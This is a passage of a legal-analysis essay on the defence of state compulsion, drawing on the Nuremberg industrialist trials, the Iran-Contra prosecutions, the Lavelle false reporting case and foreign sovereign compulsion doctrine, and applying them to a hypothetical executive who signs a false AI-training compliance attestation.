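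## What happened to company directors who said the state had forced them?

In 1947 and 1948, American military tribunals at Nuremberg tried 41 men from three German industrial groups, Flick, IG Farben and Krupp. The charges included using forced labour, and the defendants' main answer to that charge was that the government had left the companies no choice. The judges accepted this defence for four of the six Flick defendants and many of the IG Farben defendants, but for none of the Krupp defendants.

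These trials are the closest precedents for an executive who signs a false attestation. The defendants ran private companies and had no commanding officer. The government set their production quotas and sent them workers, and the defendants said that refusing would have meant ruin or a concentration camp. An executive required by government decree to sign would probably describe her position similarly.

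Some defence lawyers also argued that international law binds states and their officials but not businessmen. The Flick judges rejected this and held that an act that is criminal when an official does it is also criminal when a private person does it, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). Being a civilian could even count against a defendant. The Commission notes that prosecutors in the Farben and Krupp trials contrasted soldiers, who must obey at once, with civilians, who have much more freedom to refuse.

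### Flick: the quota the company asked for

Friedrich Flick controlled about a dozen companies that mined coal and iron and made steel, with at least 120,000 employees. The government set production quotas and punished companies that missed them. If a plant was short of workers, its managers told the state labour office, which sent foreign civilians, prisoners of war or concentration camp inmates. The judges found that managers had no other way to get workers and could not effectively object to those they were sent. The army and the SS ran the prisoners' camps beside the plants. At the Groeditz works, the SS took away sick prisoners to kill them, although the plant manager tried to prevent it.

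The judges also found that refusing was dangerous. The authorities treated anything that slowed war production as sabotage, for which the penalty was sometimes death. Even the prosecution admitted that the defendants had good reason to fear drastic action if they refused to take part.

Under Control Council Law No. 10, which governed the tribunal, a superior's order could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime. The judges decided that defendants could still plead necessity, meaning coercion by the state, as a separate defence. The prosecution argued that necessity requires a "clear and present danger". The judges replied that the secret police were always "present" in Germany and ready to punish anyone who obstructed the government. They therefore acquitted Otto Steinbrinck, Odilo Burkart, Konrad Kaletsch and Hermann Terberger of using forced labour.

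Flick and his nephew Bernhard Weiss lost the defence because of one transaction. Weiss, with Flick's knowledge and approval, had sought a larger production quota of freight cars for the group's Linke-Hofmann works. He had then helped to obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges acknowledged that the war effort required companies to use their full capacity. But the plant's managers had taken these steps on their own initiative to keep the plant busy, not out of fear.

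Flick's lawyers also asked why he should have sacrificed himself for nothing, since the state would have enslaved the workers and filled the orders without him. The prosecutors called this question "highly academic", according to the record of the American trials published under the name Nuernberg Military Tribunal. They saw no sign that Flick would have preferred idle plants to forced labour even if refusing had been safe. A signer who says the government would have found somebody else to sign can expect the same reply, unless she can show that she wanted to refuse.

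The plea did not cover everything the defendants did under the same regime. Flick and Steinbrinck belonged to a circle of businessmen and officials that gave over a million Reichsmarks a year to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Flick suggested in court that he had regarded his membership as a kind of insurance. The judges found no evidence of compulsion, and observed that some members had left the circle and were still alive, although none was as prominent as Flick or Steinbrinck. They convicted both men of supporting the SS, even though Steinbrinck had a defence over the workers in the plants. An executive would similarly have to show that she was coerced into the attestation itself, not just that she lived under a violent government.

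### IG Farben: three ways to lose the plea

Lawyers for the directors of IG Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, tried to widen the Flick ruling. One of them argues, in an extract in the Mazal Library, a collection of trial documents, that conditions under the Nazis were in themselves a clear and present danger. On this view, a defendant could plead necessity whenever refusing would have put him in clear opposition to a government programme.

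The Farben judges drew a narrower rule from three earlier judgments. The first was the main Nuremberg judgment, from which they took the idea that an order is a complete defence if it leaves the recipient no moral choice (Nuernberg Military Tribunal, volume VIII). The second was Flick, whose facts they found "strikingly similar". The third came from a tribunal in the French zone of Germany, which had convicted the steelmaker Hermann Roechling on 30 June 1948.

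Roechling had done far more than obey orders: he attended secret conferences with Hermann Göring before the war and demanded leading positions in the steel industry of the occupied countries. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, he also proposed drafting Belgians aged 18 to 25, which would have produced about 200,000 workers, and asked for Russians of about 16. The French judges convicted two directors of his company, von Gemmingen and Rodenhauser, who had agreed with the Gestapo to set up a court inside the plant that punished forced workers. They acquitted two other defendants, Ernst Roechling and Albert Maier, because the evidence did not show that either had taken any initiative in the forced-labour programme.

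The Farben judges concluded that a government decree supports a plea of necessity only if it deprives the person of a moral choice. They added that the plea is not available to a person who:

- was responsible for the existence or execution of the decree;
- did more than the decree required;
- acted on their own initiative.

The judges probably used "execution" to mean running the programme, as Roechling did for steel. Anyone who obeys a decree helps to execute it, but the judges cannot have meant the word that broadly, since they acquitted directors whose plants had used forced workers.

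Under this rule, the judges convicted five of the 23 defendants of using forced labour. They held that Farben's officials had shown initiative in obtaining concentration camp prisoners and foreign workers for the company's site at Auschwitz, so the state's programme did not excuse them. The judges acquitted the other 18 on this charge.

The exceptions could defeat many pleas by AI executives. If a decree prescribes the wording of an attestation, an executive who signs it and adds nothing has done only what the decree requires. If she also invents customer traffic to cover the hidden run, a prosecutor would ask who told her to, since the ministry could hardly have specified the details without the company's records. The more convincing the lie, the more likely it is that somebody in the company went beyond the decree. An executive whose lawyers had suggested the ministry's wording would also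 have trouble pleading compulsion, because she helped to make the decree.

Judge Paul Hebert dissented from the acquittals on forced labour. He would have convicted 15 more defendants, excluding only the three who did not sit on the company's managing board. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, he dissented because he thought that Law No. 10 allowed government compulsion only as a reason for a lower sentence, and that the evidence showed no compulsion strong enough to remove the defendants' moral choice.

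Hebert pointed out that Farben had largely set its own production quotas. Its planners, led by the defendant Carl Krauch, had matched the company's capacity to the needs of the war. He found no substantial proof that any defendant had opposed the use of forced labour. One defendant had testified that the company did not object because "we simply did not have enough workers any longer". Hebert accepted that the directors would have preferred German workers but considered this irrelevant because a person who commits a crime reluctantly is still guilty.

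His legal argument is weaker than his point about the quotas. The clause he relied on concerns orders, not threats, so the majority had good reason to treat necessity separately. But a company cannot easily claim that a quota forced it to break the law if its own staff wrote the quota. The same problem would arise if an AI company proposed a secret training run, the government approved it, and the company later described the approval as an order.

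### Krupp: what the directors stood to lose

The Krupp defendants said that the armaments ministry under Albert Speer had set compulsory quotas, that too few other workers were available, and that refusal would have had dire consequences (Nuernberg Military Tribunal, volume IX). The judges rejected this plea entirely in their decision, which they gave the day after the Farben sentences.

The judges remarked that the necessity defence had usually involved threats by individuals, not governments, and that its use by industrialists was new. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, they took their test from an American textbook. It required that the act was done to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, that there was no other adequate way of escape, and that the remedy was not out of proportion to the evil.

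The judges were generous in two respects. They assessed the danger by what each defendant honestly believed, whereas the International Criminal Court now also asks whether a reasonable person would have shared the fear. They also required the defendants only to raise a reasonable doubt about whether they had been coerced. The defendants still failed, for several reasons.

The Krupp judges rejected the defence partly because the directors had wanted the workers. They held that compulsion must make a person do something he would not otherwise have done, so he has no defence if his will "coincides" with that of the people giving the orders. In Flick, apart from the freight-car episode, the defendants had not wanted foreign workers or prisoners of war. In Krupp, the judges found an "ardent desire to employ forced labour".

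The judges also thought that the defendants had less to fear than they claimed. If they had refused, Alfried Krupp would most likely have lost his plant and the others their jobs. All of them were important in German industry and had influential friends. The defence itself had produced a document about a General Thoenissen, whom the High Command dismissed from the service after he refused to deport French workers to Germany. His case is some evidence of what happened to senior men who refused, though it does not prove what would have happened to a factory manager.

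The judges added that the plea would be doubtful even if the directors had risked being sent to a concentration camp. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal record, they would have been no worse off there than the thousands of people they exposed to starvation and air raids every day. The judges also noted that a handful of directors had protected themselves at the expense of thousands of workers.

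The judges then pointed to what they called a "flat contradiction" in the defence. The directors said they had obeyed the authorities because they feared grievous injury, but also that they had taken great risks to help the workers and had even defied the Gestapo. For example, the Gestapo had ordered interference with the pregnancies of workers from eastern Europe. A company doctor did not want to comply but was afraid to refuse without support, and the defence claimed that the firm had backed him completely. The judges reasoned that if the directors could defy the Gestapo in this way, there was less reason to believe that fear of it controlled everything else they did.

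The contradiction is real but can be overstated, because a person may dare to disobey in secret or in a small matter and still be too frightened to refuse openly. The judgment quotes an affidavit about Robert Waller, a Jewish engineer whom the firm dismissed in 1938 under pressure from other employees. Max Ihn, one of the defendants, had arranged to pay him about eight months' salary without the authorities' knowledge so that he could emigrate. This does not show that Ihn could have safely refused to use forced labour during the war. An executive who secretly gave inspectors a hint about the hidden run could make the same argument if prosecutors said the hint proved she had not been afraid.

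The hardest case was Ewald Loeser, who had resigned from Krupp during the war after disagreements over policy. The presiding judge, Hu Anderson, was convinced Loeser had belonged to the resistance since before he joined the company in 1937. The Gestapo had arrested Loeser over the July 1944 plot against Hitler, and he survived only because Allied troops arrived before his trial. Anderson agreed that Loeser was guilty but thought the time he had already spent in prison was enough punishment. The other judges sentenced him to seven years. Resigning did not absolve Loeser of what he had done at the company, and it would not absolve an executive who signed a false attestation and then resigned in protest.

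The table gives the outcomes on the forced-labour charge. Some of the prison terms also covered other crimes, such as plunder.

| Trial | What the judges asked | Convicted | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flick | Was there a clear and present danger? | 2 of 6 | 2½ and 7 years |
| IG Farben | Was a moral choice possible? | 5 of 23 | 6 to 8 years |
| Krupp | Did the act avoid a serious and irreparable evil, without doing disproportionate harm? | 11 of 12 | Just under 3 years to 12 years |

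The twelfth Krupp defendant, Karl Pfirsch, was acquitted for insufficient evidence. Alfried Krupp was sentenced to twelve years in prison and forfeited all his property, although Anderson disagreed with the forfeiture. A review of *Warum wurde Krupp verurteilt?*, a 1950 defence of the firm by Alfried's uncle Tilo von Wilmowsky, reports that the US High Commissioner released the men and returned the fortune in 1951. Because this decision came from an official rather than a court of appeal, it did not overturn the judges' legal reasoning.

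### What a court would ask an executive

A court that followed these judgments would first ask who took the initiative. It would look for the first message that proposed hiding the training run and for the person who worked out how to disguise the chip-hours. It would also consider what happened before the attestation. If the company had asked the government for the secret contract, as Weiss asked for more freight cars, the executive could not easily claim that the state had forced her to lie to protect the contract.

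Prosecutors would also ask who profited. None of the three tribunals treated profit as a separate test, but it helps to show what the accused wanted. A company that earned a large fee from the run had a reason to sign without any threat, though the person who signed may still have been afraid. Under the Krupp approach, the court would have to decide whether she would have signed without the threat, which is difficult to prove either way. A sensible court would probably give more weight to her behaviour before the threat than to whether the company made money after it.

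A plea of compulsion depends on what would probably have happened to the director if he had refused, not on the worst thing the government had ever done to anyone. Lawyers could look at what happened to executives at other companies who refused to sign. If those executives only lost their jobs, the plea would look weak, as it did for the Krupp directors. The comparison would be less useful if the other executives were more famous or had protectors in the government. The Flick judges allowed for such differences when they noted that the men who had left Himmler's circle were less prominent.

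A recorded objection would help a director's defence but should not be essential. Hebert relied heavily on the absence of opposition at Farben, but the Flick judges did not require protest from the men they acquitted, only some of whom appeared to have had misgivings. The Krupp judges cited the protests of General von Falkenhausen, the military commander in Belgium, who repeatedly objected to the deportation of Belgian workers. He had far more power than most managers, so an executive's silence is weak evidence against her if she had no safe way to object. It is stronger evidence if she sent the ministry twenty emails about delivery dates and none about the false figures.

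### From forced labour to a false signature

The tribunals came closest to addressing signatures in a short passage of the Flick judgment. The defendants had signed or initialled reports and other documents about forced workers in their plants. The judges found that these were "for the most part obligatory" under the government's rules and treated them as part of the compulsion. That helps an executive who signed because a decree required it. But the documents in Flick were evidence of another crime, and the judges did not discuss whether any of them was false. For an executive accused of falsifying treaty compliance, signing the false report is itself the crime, and a decree may require a report without requiring false statements in it.

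In a separate trial of German judges and justice officials, the tribunal convicted Franz Schlegelberger even though he had signed criminal orders reluctantly and later resigned, according to Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Case*. He had helped to run the justice ministry, so his case is a better guide to how a tribunal might treat a minister than a company executive. His signatures also put persecution into effect rather than hiding facts.

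The main reason to be more lenient with a false signature is that it may do less harm. The Krupp judges weighed the loss of a factory against the enslavement of thousands of people. A false figure for chip-hours may injure nobody, so a serious threat to the signer could more easily outweigh it. The judges did not rule out loss of property as a serious and irreparable evil, so under their test she might even argue that the seizure of her company qualified, although most modern rules on duress would reject that argument.

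In another respect, an executive who signs a false compliance statement has a weaker defence than the Flick defendants had. They did not control the labour programme, and the state could send prisoners to their plants whether they agreed or not. A government can forge the executive's name or replace her, but it needs her cooperation to get a credible statement from her.

The Flick acquittals are also a weak authority today. They rested largely on a general climate of terror, which would probably not have satisfied the majority in Al Hassan. The Flick judges regarded the decisions of other American tribunals at Nuremberg as advice they were free to ignore. The initiative test is more likely to survive, because it resembles the modern rules on prior fault. A prosecutor can cite Weiss's freight cars against an executive who volunteered for the secret run, but her lawyer would find it harder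 to persuade a court to follow Burkart's acquittal.

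## How have courts treated people whom a government told to lie or stay silent?

American courts do not treat an order to lie as a defence in itself. Evidence of the order can still help a defendant if the prosecution must prove that he knew he was breaking the law. Courts have been somewhat more willing to excuse companies that withheld documents because another country's law forbade disclosing them. No American court appears to have excused a deliberate lie because a foreign government required it.

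The fullest record of trials for lying on a government's behalf comes from Washington, forty years after the Nuremberg trials.

### Oliver North's twelve charges

In the mid-1980s Congress barred American intelligence agencies from giving military help to the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. President Ronald Reagan wanted to sustain the rebels. Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the White House's National Security Council staff, secretly organised weapons and money for them. He also helped sell American missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon, and some of the proceeds went to the Contras.

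Congress asked about North's work with the Contras more than once. In the autumn of 1985 his superior, National Security Adviser Robert McFarlane, falsely denied it in three letters. In August 1986 North repeated the denial in person to members of the House Intelligence Committee. When a Lebanese newspaper exposed the missile sales in November 1986, North helped write a false chronology of them and shredded documents.

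A special prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, brought North to trial in early 1989. Walsh had to drop the main conspiracy charge, leaving twelve counts, because the administration would not release secret documents that North needed for his defence.

| Count | Charge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Obstructing Congress and making false statements to it in the three letters of 1985 | Not guilty |
| 5 | Obstructing Congress by lying to the House Intelligence Committee in August 1986 | Not guilty |
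| 6 | Obstructing Congress, or helping others to, in November 1986 | Guilty |
| 7–8 | Obstructing the Attorney General's inquiry and lying to him | Not guilty |
| 9 | Destroying, altering and removing official documents | Guilty |
| 10 | Accepting a home security system as an illegal gift | Guilty |
| 11 | Spending $4,300 of the Contras' traveller's cheques on himself | Not guilty |
| 12 | Conspiring to misuse a tax-exempt charity to raise money for weapons | Not guilty |

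*United States v. Oliver L. North*, an account of the case by the Office of Independent Counsel, which prosecuted it, reports that the two sides agreed on most of the facts. North admitted in court that he had lied to Congress. He said that his superiors knew and approved of everything he did, and that he had felt like "a pawn in a chess game being played by giants". He testified that he had known lying was wrong but had never thought it was unlawful.

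According to the Associated Press' *Jury to hear North case*, Judge Gerhard Gesell told Oliver North's jury that nobody, not even the president, could legally order anyone to break the law. The jurors could consider approval from North's superiors when deciding what he had intended, but only if a superior had given him "clear, direct instructions to act at a given time in a given way", he had no lawful way to carry them out, and he reasonably believed that they were legal.

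Philip Lacovara, a former counsel to the Watergate special prosecutor, argued in *A Case of Missing Prologues* that these conditions were unrealistic, because presidents depend on aides who work out what is wanted without waiting for exact instructions, and American officers learn to use their initiative. He compared North to the knights who killed Thomas Becket after hearing Henry II complain about him. The comparison also fits a ministry that wants a false attestation. A careful minister might say that he trusts the paperwork will cause no difficulty, but would not ask in writing for a lie about chip-hours. Under Gesell's instruction, a signer who acted on that hint could not use it as a defence.

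The verdicts only partly match whether North was acting on orders. The jury acquitted him of every charge of lying to Congress before the scandal broke, when he had been protecting a secret operation at his superiors' request. It convicted him of helping with the cover-up in November 1986, although he said that his superiors had taken part in that too. Jurors do not give reasons for their verdicts, but Gesell said at the sentencing that the jury had seen North as a subordinate of "a few cynical superiors" and had given him the benefit of the doubt, while holding him responsible for what he did when the truth was coming out. He sentenced North to probation, a fine of $150,000 and 1,200 hours of community service.

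McFarlane, who had signed the three letters, pleaded guilty in 1988 to withholding information from Congress and received probation. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him in 1992. McFarlane therefore had a conviction, at least until the pardon, while the jury acquitted the subordinate whose work the false letters concealed. This is a reason to doubt that a court will treat the signature as a formality and look for the person who arranged the lie.

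### What the appeals judges said about approval

North appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington. His lawyers argued that Gesell should have told the jury about the strongest form of the authorization defence, in which a superior's apparent approval is a complete defence if the defendant relied on it reasonably and in good faith. They cited *Barker*, a 1976 decision in which the same court reversed the convictions of two men who had broken into the office of Daniel Ellsberg's psychiatrist. Ellsberg had leaked the Pentagon Papers, and the burglars believed they were on a secret national security mission for the White House.

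In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit said that following orders "without more" cannot make an illegal act legal, and that American courts have historically been averse to a "Nuremberg" defence. The court decided that *Barker* had left no rule to apply, because the two judges who favoured the burglars had given different reasons. One of them, Robert Merhige, would have excused a person who reasonably relied on a statement of the law by an official responsible for interpreting or enforcing it. He voted for the burglars even though nobody had given them such a statement.

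That did not make the orders irrelevant to every charge. The judges looked at what the prosecution had to prove on each count.

To convict North on Count 6, prosecutors had to prove that he had acted "corruptly" to obstruct Congress. They did not have to prove that he knew this was a crime, so his superiors' approval was at most evidence of his motive. The judges refused to let a good motive excuse him. If it could, they wrote, jurors could acquit an official who hid documents from Congress because they shared his moral views.

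Count 9 was different because both sides agreed that the prosecution had to prove North knew he was acting unlawfully. On that question the jury should have heard everything his superiors had said and done, however vague. North had testified that William Casey, the director of the CIA, told him to get rid of things that weren't necessary, that McFarlane told him to fix some documents to match what Congress had been told, and that he had watched the next National Security Adviser destroy a paper signed by the president. Although none of this met Gesell's test of a clear and direct instruction, it might have led North to think that the president's wishes overrode an internal rule about keeping documents. Even an unreasonable belief would have been enough if the jury thought it genuine. The judges reversed the conviction on Count 9 partly for this reason.

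They added that the point also applies to a company employee, who may show the jury what colleagues told him if the charge requires proof that he knew his conduct was unlawful.

The judges disagreed. Chief Judge Patricia Wald thought North's belief should have to be reasonable and would have upheld the conviction. Judge Laurence Silberman would have reversed Count 6 as well.

All three of North's convictions were overturned because his testimony to Congress might have influenced trial witnesses, not because he had followed orders. Congress had compelled him to testify in July 1987 and had promised that nobody would use his testimony against him. He spoke for six days on live television, and most of the later witnesses at his trial had seen or read some of it. The D.C. Circuit held that prosecutors had to show that North's testimony had not affected what the witnesses said, even by refreshing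 their memories. Back before Gesell, McFarlane said that North's testimony had coloured his own. The prosecutor dropped the case, and Gesell dismissed the charges in September 1991. A parliament or treaty body that makes a similar promise to get the full story of a false attestation quickly could undermine a later prosecution in the same way, at least in the United States.

The reasoning on Count 9 could help some signers charged under section 1001, where prosecutors must also prove that defendants knew their conduct was unlawful. An executive who believed the ministry's story about a confidential annex could show the jury the emails in which officials described it. But even a clear note from her minister would not help a deputy minister who knew that lying to inspectors was illegal.

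### John Poindexter and the president's memory

John Poindexter succeeded McFarlane as National Security Adviser in December 1985. In July 1986 he sent Congress letters that repeated McFarlane's false denials. After North lied to the House committee that August, Poindexter sent him the computer message "Well done." In November Poindexter told the House and Senate intelligence committees that he had learned of a 1985 missile shipment to Iran only in January 1986.

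Poindexter changed his account of his orders. In 1987 he told Congress that he had deliberately kept President Reagan ignorant of the transfer of money to the Contras, so that Reagan could deny knowing about it. At his trial in 1990 he argued that Reagan had approved his actions. The two accounts concerned partly different acts, but the change cannot have made the second more believable. Poindexter did not testify at the trial, and relied on Reagan to confirm the approval.

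Reagan gave seven hours of videotaped evidence and tried to help. He called the Iran operation "a covert action that was taken at my behest", and said of the July letters that he might have used a little profanity if he had written them himself. But he remembered almost nothing specific. He said he would not have authorised Poindexter to make false statements to Congress, and that he didn't think there had been any. The jury convicted Poindexter on all five counts, two of them for false statements. Judge Harold Greene sentenced him to six months in prison, according to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. John M. Poindexter*.

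The D.C. Circuit reversed these convictions in November 1991, again because of testimony that Congress had compelled. Two of the three judges also thought the obstruction statute was too vague to cover a person who simply lied to Congress. But they rejected Poindexter's argument that the false-statements law did not cover lies to Congress (*United States of America v. John M. Poindexter*, 1991). In 1996 Congress extended the obstruction statute to such lies by defining "corruptly" to include making a false or misleading statement.

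Poindexter's trial shows how hard it is to prove a spoken order from the top. The best witness is the person who gave the order, who may also face charges or may have forgotten it. North had even less help, because Gesell would not make Reagan testify. The appeals court agreed with Gesell because nothing suggested that Reagan had approved the destruction of documents, even if he wanted the operations kept secret. Silberman thought this had denied North a fair trial, since North worked one step below the president and claimed to have been doing his bidding.

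The majority's distinction between secrecy and destruction would matter in almost any treaty case. A president can approve a secret training run without telling anyone to sign a false form, so an executive who can prove an order to keep the run secret has not proved an order to falsify the form.

### On whom may an American defendant rely?

American federal law gives a defendant several narrower ways to rely on an official. Under one of these, real authority, a person who carried out an act has usually committed no crime if the official had legal power to approve it, as when the police lawfully use an informer to buy drugs. Most federal courts do not accept that the official merely seemed to have that power, which is why few have followed *Barker*. No American official has a general power to approve false statements to Congress or to a regulator.

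A defendant can also rely on an official's statement of what the law is. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the chairman of a state commission investigating subversion had told witnesses that they could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. The advice was wrong because an Ohio statute gave them immunity, which removed the right to refuse. Ohio prosecuted them for refusing. The Supreme Court threw out the convictions of those who had relied on the advice, since a state may not punish people for doing what it told them they could do.

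The witnesses in *Raley* stayed silent rather than lying, but the principle could in theory cover a false statement. It applies only if the official is responsible for that area of law and the defendant relied on the advice reasonably. Federal courts also generally require the advice to come from the government that is prosecuting, so assurances from an executive's own ministry would not stop an American prosecutor. They might show what she believed, as on North's Count 9, but that would help her less.

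Under the US Manual for Courts-Martial, soldiers can use obedience to orders as a defence unless they knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it. This rule is close to Article 33, but it applies to any military offence, not just war crimes. The best-known defendant to lose under it is Lieutenant William Calley, who said that his company commander had ordered him to kill the villagers of My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. The courts held that even if he had received that order, anyone of ordinary sense would have known that killing them was illegal.

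Lacovara thought that Gesell should have applied this rule to North, a serving Marine. He also cited the Model Penal Code, which excuses a member of the armed forces who merely carries out a superior's order and does not know that it is unlawful. The argument has some force for a soldier ordered to keep a secret, but it is weaker for North, who invented many of the details himself. Neither rule covers civilians, such as a deputy minister or a company executive.

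Even a soldier would find it hard to apply the rule to a false form. Military law makes it an offence to sign an official document knowing it is false and intending to deceive. Every officer learns this early, so an order to sign one should look suspicious at once. But commanders gave such orders in Vietnam, and many people obeyed them.

### False bombing reports in Vietnam

In early 1972, American aircraft over North Vietnam could generally attack air defences only if those defences fired at them or locked on with radar. The Air Force called this "protective reaction". General John Lavelle, who commanded the air war from Saigon, thought the rule was getting his crews killed. The North Vietnamese had linked their radars so that they could launch a missile before a pilot had any warning, so he considered the defences always active. He began to plan strikes in advance and describe them as protective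 reactions.

On 23 January 1972 Lavelle directed one of these strikes, against an airfield, from his control room. The lead pilot reported that he had hit the target and met no enemy reaction. Lavelle said, "We cannot report 'no reaction.'" He later claimed he had meant that crews should mention the enemy's radar, which would have been true (Correll, 2006, *Lavelle*). His subordinates took him to mean that they had to invent enemy fire.

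Two days later the order reached Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand. A crew he was debriefing told him that nobody had fired at them but that they had instructions to say otherwise. Franks asked his supervisor, who told him to "make it look real", and then the officer in charge, who confirmed the instruction. Franks then wrote that the crew had met 10 to 15 rounds of anti-aircraft fire. Other false reports followed, and some named a missile site as the target when the aircraft had bombed trucks or supplies.

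Franks could not easily complain at the base, because the officer responsible for hearing complaints was also the deputy commander and knew about the practice. He wrote to his senator instead. An Air Force inspector flew to Saigon the day after the letter reached General John Ryan, the service's chief of staff. Nearly everybody talked freely to the inspector.

Ryan told Congress that there had been about 28 unauthorised missions, with evidence of false reporting in three and an unknown number of other false reports. He thought Lavelle's worst offence was putting his people in a position where they had to falsify reports. Ryan removed him from command and considered a court-martial, but decided that losing the command was punishment enough. Lavelle retired two ranks lower, as a major general, but kept a four-star general's pension.

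The Air Force punished nobody else. Franks formally accused Lavelle and 23 others of offences that included false reporting, and the Secretary of the Air Force dismissed the charges within three weeks. Three of the senior officers involved later became four-star generals, and one of them, Charles Gabriel, went on to lead the Air Force. Franks found his job at the base so difficult after the press identified him that he asked for a transfer, and he became a clerk typist.

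Gabriel had commanded the wing at Udorn. He told the Senate that he would have questioned an order to bomb civilians, but that these were military targets and he assumed Lavelle had the authority. His wing also sent accurate reports to headquarters through a restricted channel, so he supposed that the false ones were for readers who had no need to know the truth. Many senators accepted that Lavelle's subordinates could not tell how high the orders came from. This reasoning excuses a subordinate who knew that a report was false, because he trusted the chain of command. No court tested it, and it is more generous than anything the judges said in North's case.

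An AI company might similarly keep accurate logs for the ministry and give the inspectors a false attestation. An engineer who saw both might honestly believe that the government had decided who should know what. But the accurate logs would prove that the company knew the attestation was false.

Lavelle may have had better authority for the bombing than he could show in 1972. White House tapes record President Richard Nixon saying, before the dismissal, that attacks on missile sites should be called "ordinary protective reaction". Afterwards he called Lavelle an innocent man. In 2009 an Air Force board concluded that Nixon and the chain of command had authorised the bombing, and President Barack Obama nominated Lavelle for his old rank. *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said Nixon had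 never issued formal orders. The Senate committee let the nomination lapse.

The false reports were one obstacle to restoring Lavelle's rank, and the committee's leaders complained that the Air Force had not taken the reports seriously enough. William Webster, a former FBI director, reviewed the case and reported in 2015 that Lavelle's superiors had approved the strikes orally or by implication. Webster found him not legally culpable for the false reports, but thought he bore some responsibility for them because he had not made his meaning clear. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Clearing the Air on Lavelle* (2023) describes how the question of his rank then moved between offices for years. It was still before Congress in August 2025, when Representative Don Bacon's *Recommendation with Respect to the Retired Rank of General John D. Lavelle* (2025) proposed requiring the Secretary of Defense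 to recommend, by 30 September 2026, whether to restore him to full general.

Openly acknowledged approval from the very top seems to have protected people better. In 1969 and 1970 the Air Force secretly bombed Cambodia, and Nixon authorised a system of reports that placed the targets in South Vietnam. Major Hal Knight, who supervised a radar site that guided the bombers, burned the papers showing the real targets and sent in false ones. He told the Senate about it in 1973. Nobody went on trial for the reports, and a House committee voted down an article of impeachment against Nixon over the secret bombing. The Air Force historian Wayne Thompson, quoted by Correll, says the revelation also weakened the case against Lavelle's subordinates. None of these cases reached a court, so they show what a government will tolerate from people who lie for it but are weak evidence of what a court would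 decide.

### Britain: no defence, but some permits

English law has no general defence of superior orders, for soldiers or anybody else. The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey acknowledged that a court-martial might have a soldier shot for disobeying an order and a jury might have him hanged for obeying it.

The modern authority is *Yip Chiu-Cheung v The Queen* (1994), a drug case decided by the Privy Council, then Hong Kong's final court of appeal. An American undercover agent named Needham had agreed with Yip to carry heroin from Hong Kong to Australia, in order to catch the traffickers, and the Hong Kong police had agreed to let him through. Yip argued that he could not be guilty of conspiracy because his only partner was a policeman doing his job. The judges upheld his conviction. They held that Needham, despite his good motive, had intended to commit a crime by exporting heroin without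 a licence, and that neither the police nor the government could authorise a crime. They also observed that nobody would have considered prosecuting Needham.

That last remark explains how a country can manage without the defence. Prosecutors in England can decline to charge someone who had good reasons for breaking the law on orders, and a judge can reduce the sentence if they do. This arrangement suits the government that gave the order, but it is much less useful to a signer whose government has since fallen, because the decision then belongs to people who have no reason to protect her.

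Parliament has also created exceptions. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can authorise acts abroad by the intelligence services that would otherwise be crimes under British law. A 2021 statute allows the police and several other bodies to authorise crimes by undercover agents. Both statutes require formal authorisation in advance, so an official who merely received an instruction cannot rely on them. Neither statute binds a foreign court.

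Academic lawyers disagree about whether England should adopt a defence of superior orders. Shlomit Wallerstein argued against it in 2010, while *England and the Superior Orders Defence* (2015) favours a middle path. The choice would probably make little difference for someone who knew that a statement was false. An English court would refuse the defence because English law doesn't recognise it, and an American court-martial would usually refuse it because the order was obviously unlawful.

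### When a foreign government gives the order

A signer who travels abroad might face a court that has no obligation to her government. American courts address part of this problem through the doctrine of foreign sovereign compulsion, which developed mainly in antitrust cases where companies said that another state had ordered them to fix prices or refuse customers. In a 1970 case, the Venezuelan government had forbidden oil companies to supply a particular refiner. A federal judge in Delaware held that the companies had no real choice and could not be liable for refusing to sell.

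Courts and the American antitrust agencies generally look for three things:

- the foreign government ordered the conduct, and did not merely allow or encourage it;
- a refusal would have brought criminal penalties or other severe sanctions;
- the company could carry out the order entirely within that government's own territory.

The Supreme Court has never fully settled the doctrine, and judges often reach similar results through comity, the practice of respecting another country's laws and interests.

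The longest test of these ideas was a lawsuit over vitamin C. In 2005 American buyers sued several Chinese manufacturers for agreeing to limit exports and raise prices. The companies did not deny coordinating, but said Chinese law had required it. China's Ministry of Commerce told the court the same in a 2006 brief.

The trial judge did not believe that Chinese law had required the companies' arrangement. A Chinese trade association had earlier described it as voluntary self-regulation, and in 2002 China had told the World Trade Organization that it had given up its export controls on vitamin C. After a trial in 2013, the two remaining companies faced a judgment of about $147 million. In 2016 an appeals court in New York reversed it, holding that American judges must accept a foreign government's reasonable explanation of its own law when that government appears before them.

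In 2018, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* that federal courts should give a foreign government's statement about its own law respectful consideration but are not bound by it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts should consider how clear, thorough and well supported the statement is, why the government made it, how transparent that country's legal system is, what authority the official has, and whether the statement fits what the government has said before.

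The case went back to the appeals court, and the companies won again in August 2021. Two of the three judges, now reading the Chinese rules for themselves, concluded that Chinese law had required the companies to coordinate. They ordered the trial court to dismiss the case on grounds of comity. The third judge dissented. The result is encouraging for anyone who can prove a real legal command, although the case took sixteen years and only money was at stake.

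Defendants rarely raise the doctrine in criminal cases. In 2001 a federal judge in Philadelphia refused to apply it to executives of a resin manufacturer charged with selling to Cuba through foreign affiliates. Canadian and British law forbade companies to obey the American embargo, but the judge found that neither country's law required the sales. An AI executive would meet the same objection if a decree required her to file an attestation but did not require it to be false.

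### The auditors who could not hand over their papers

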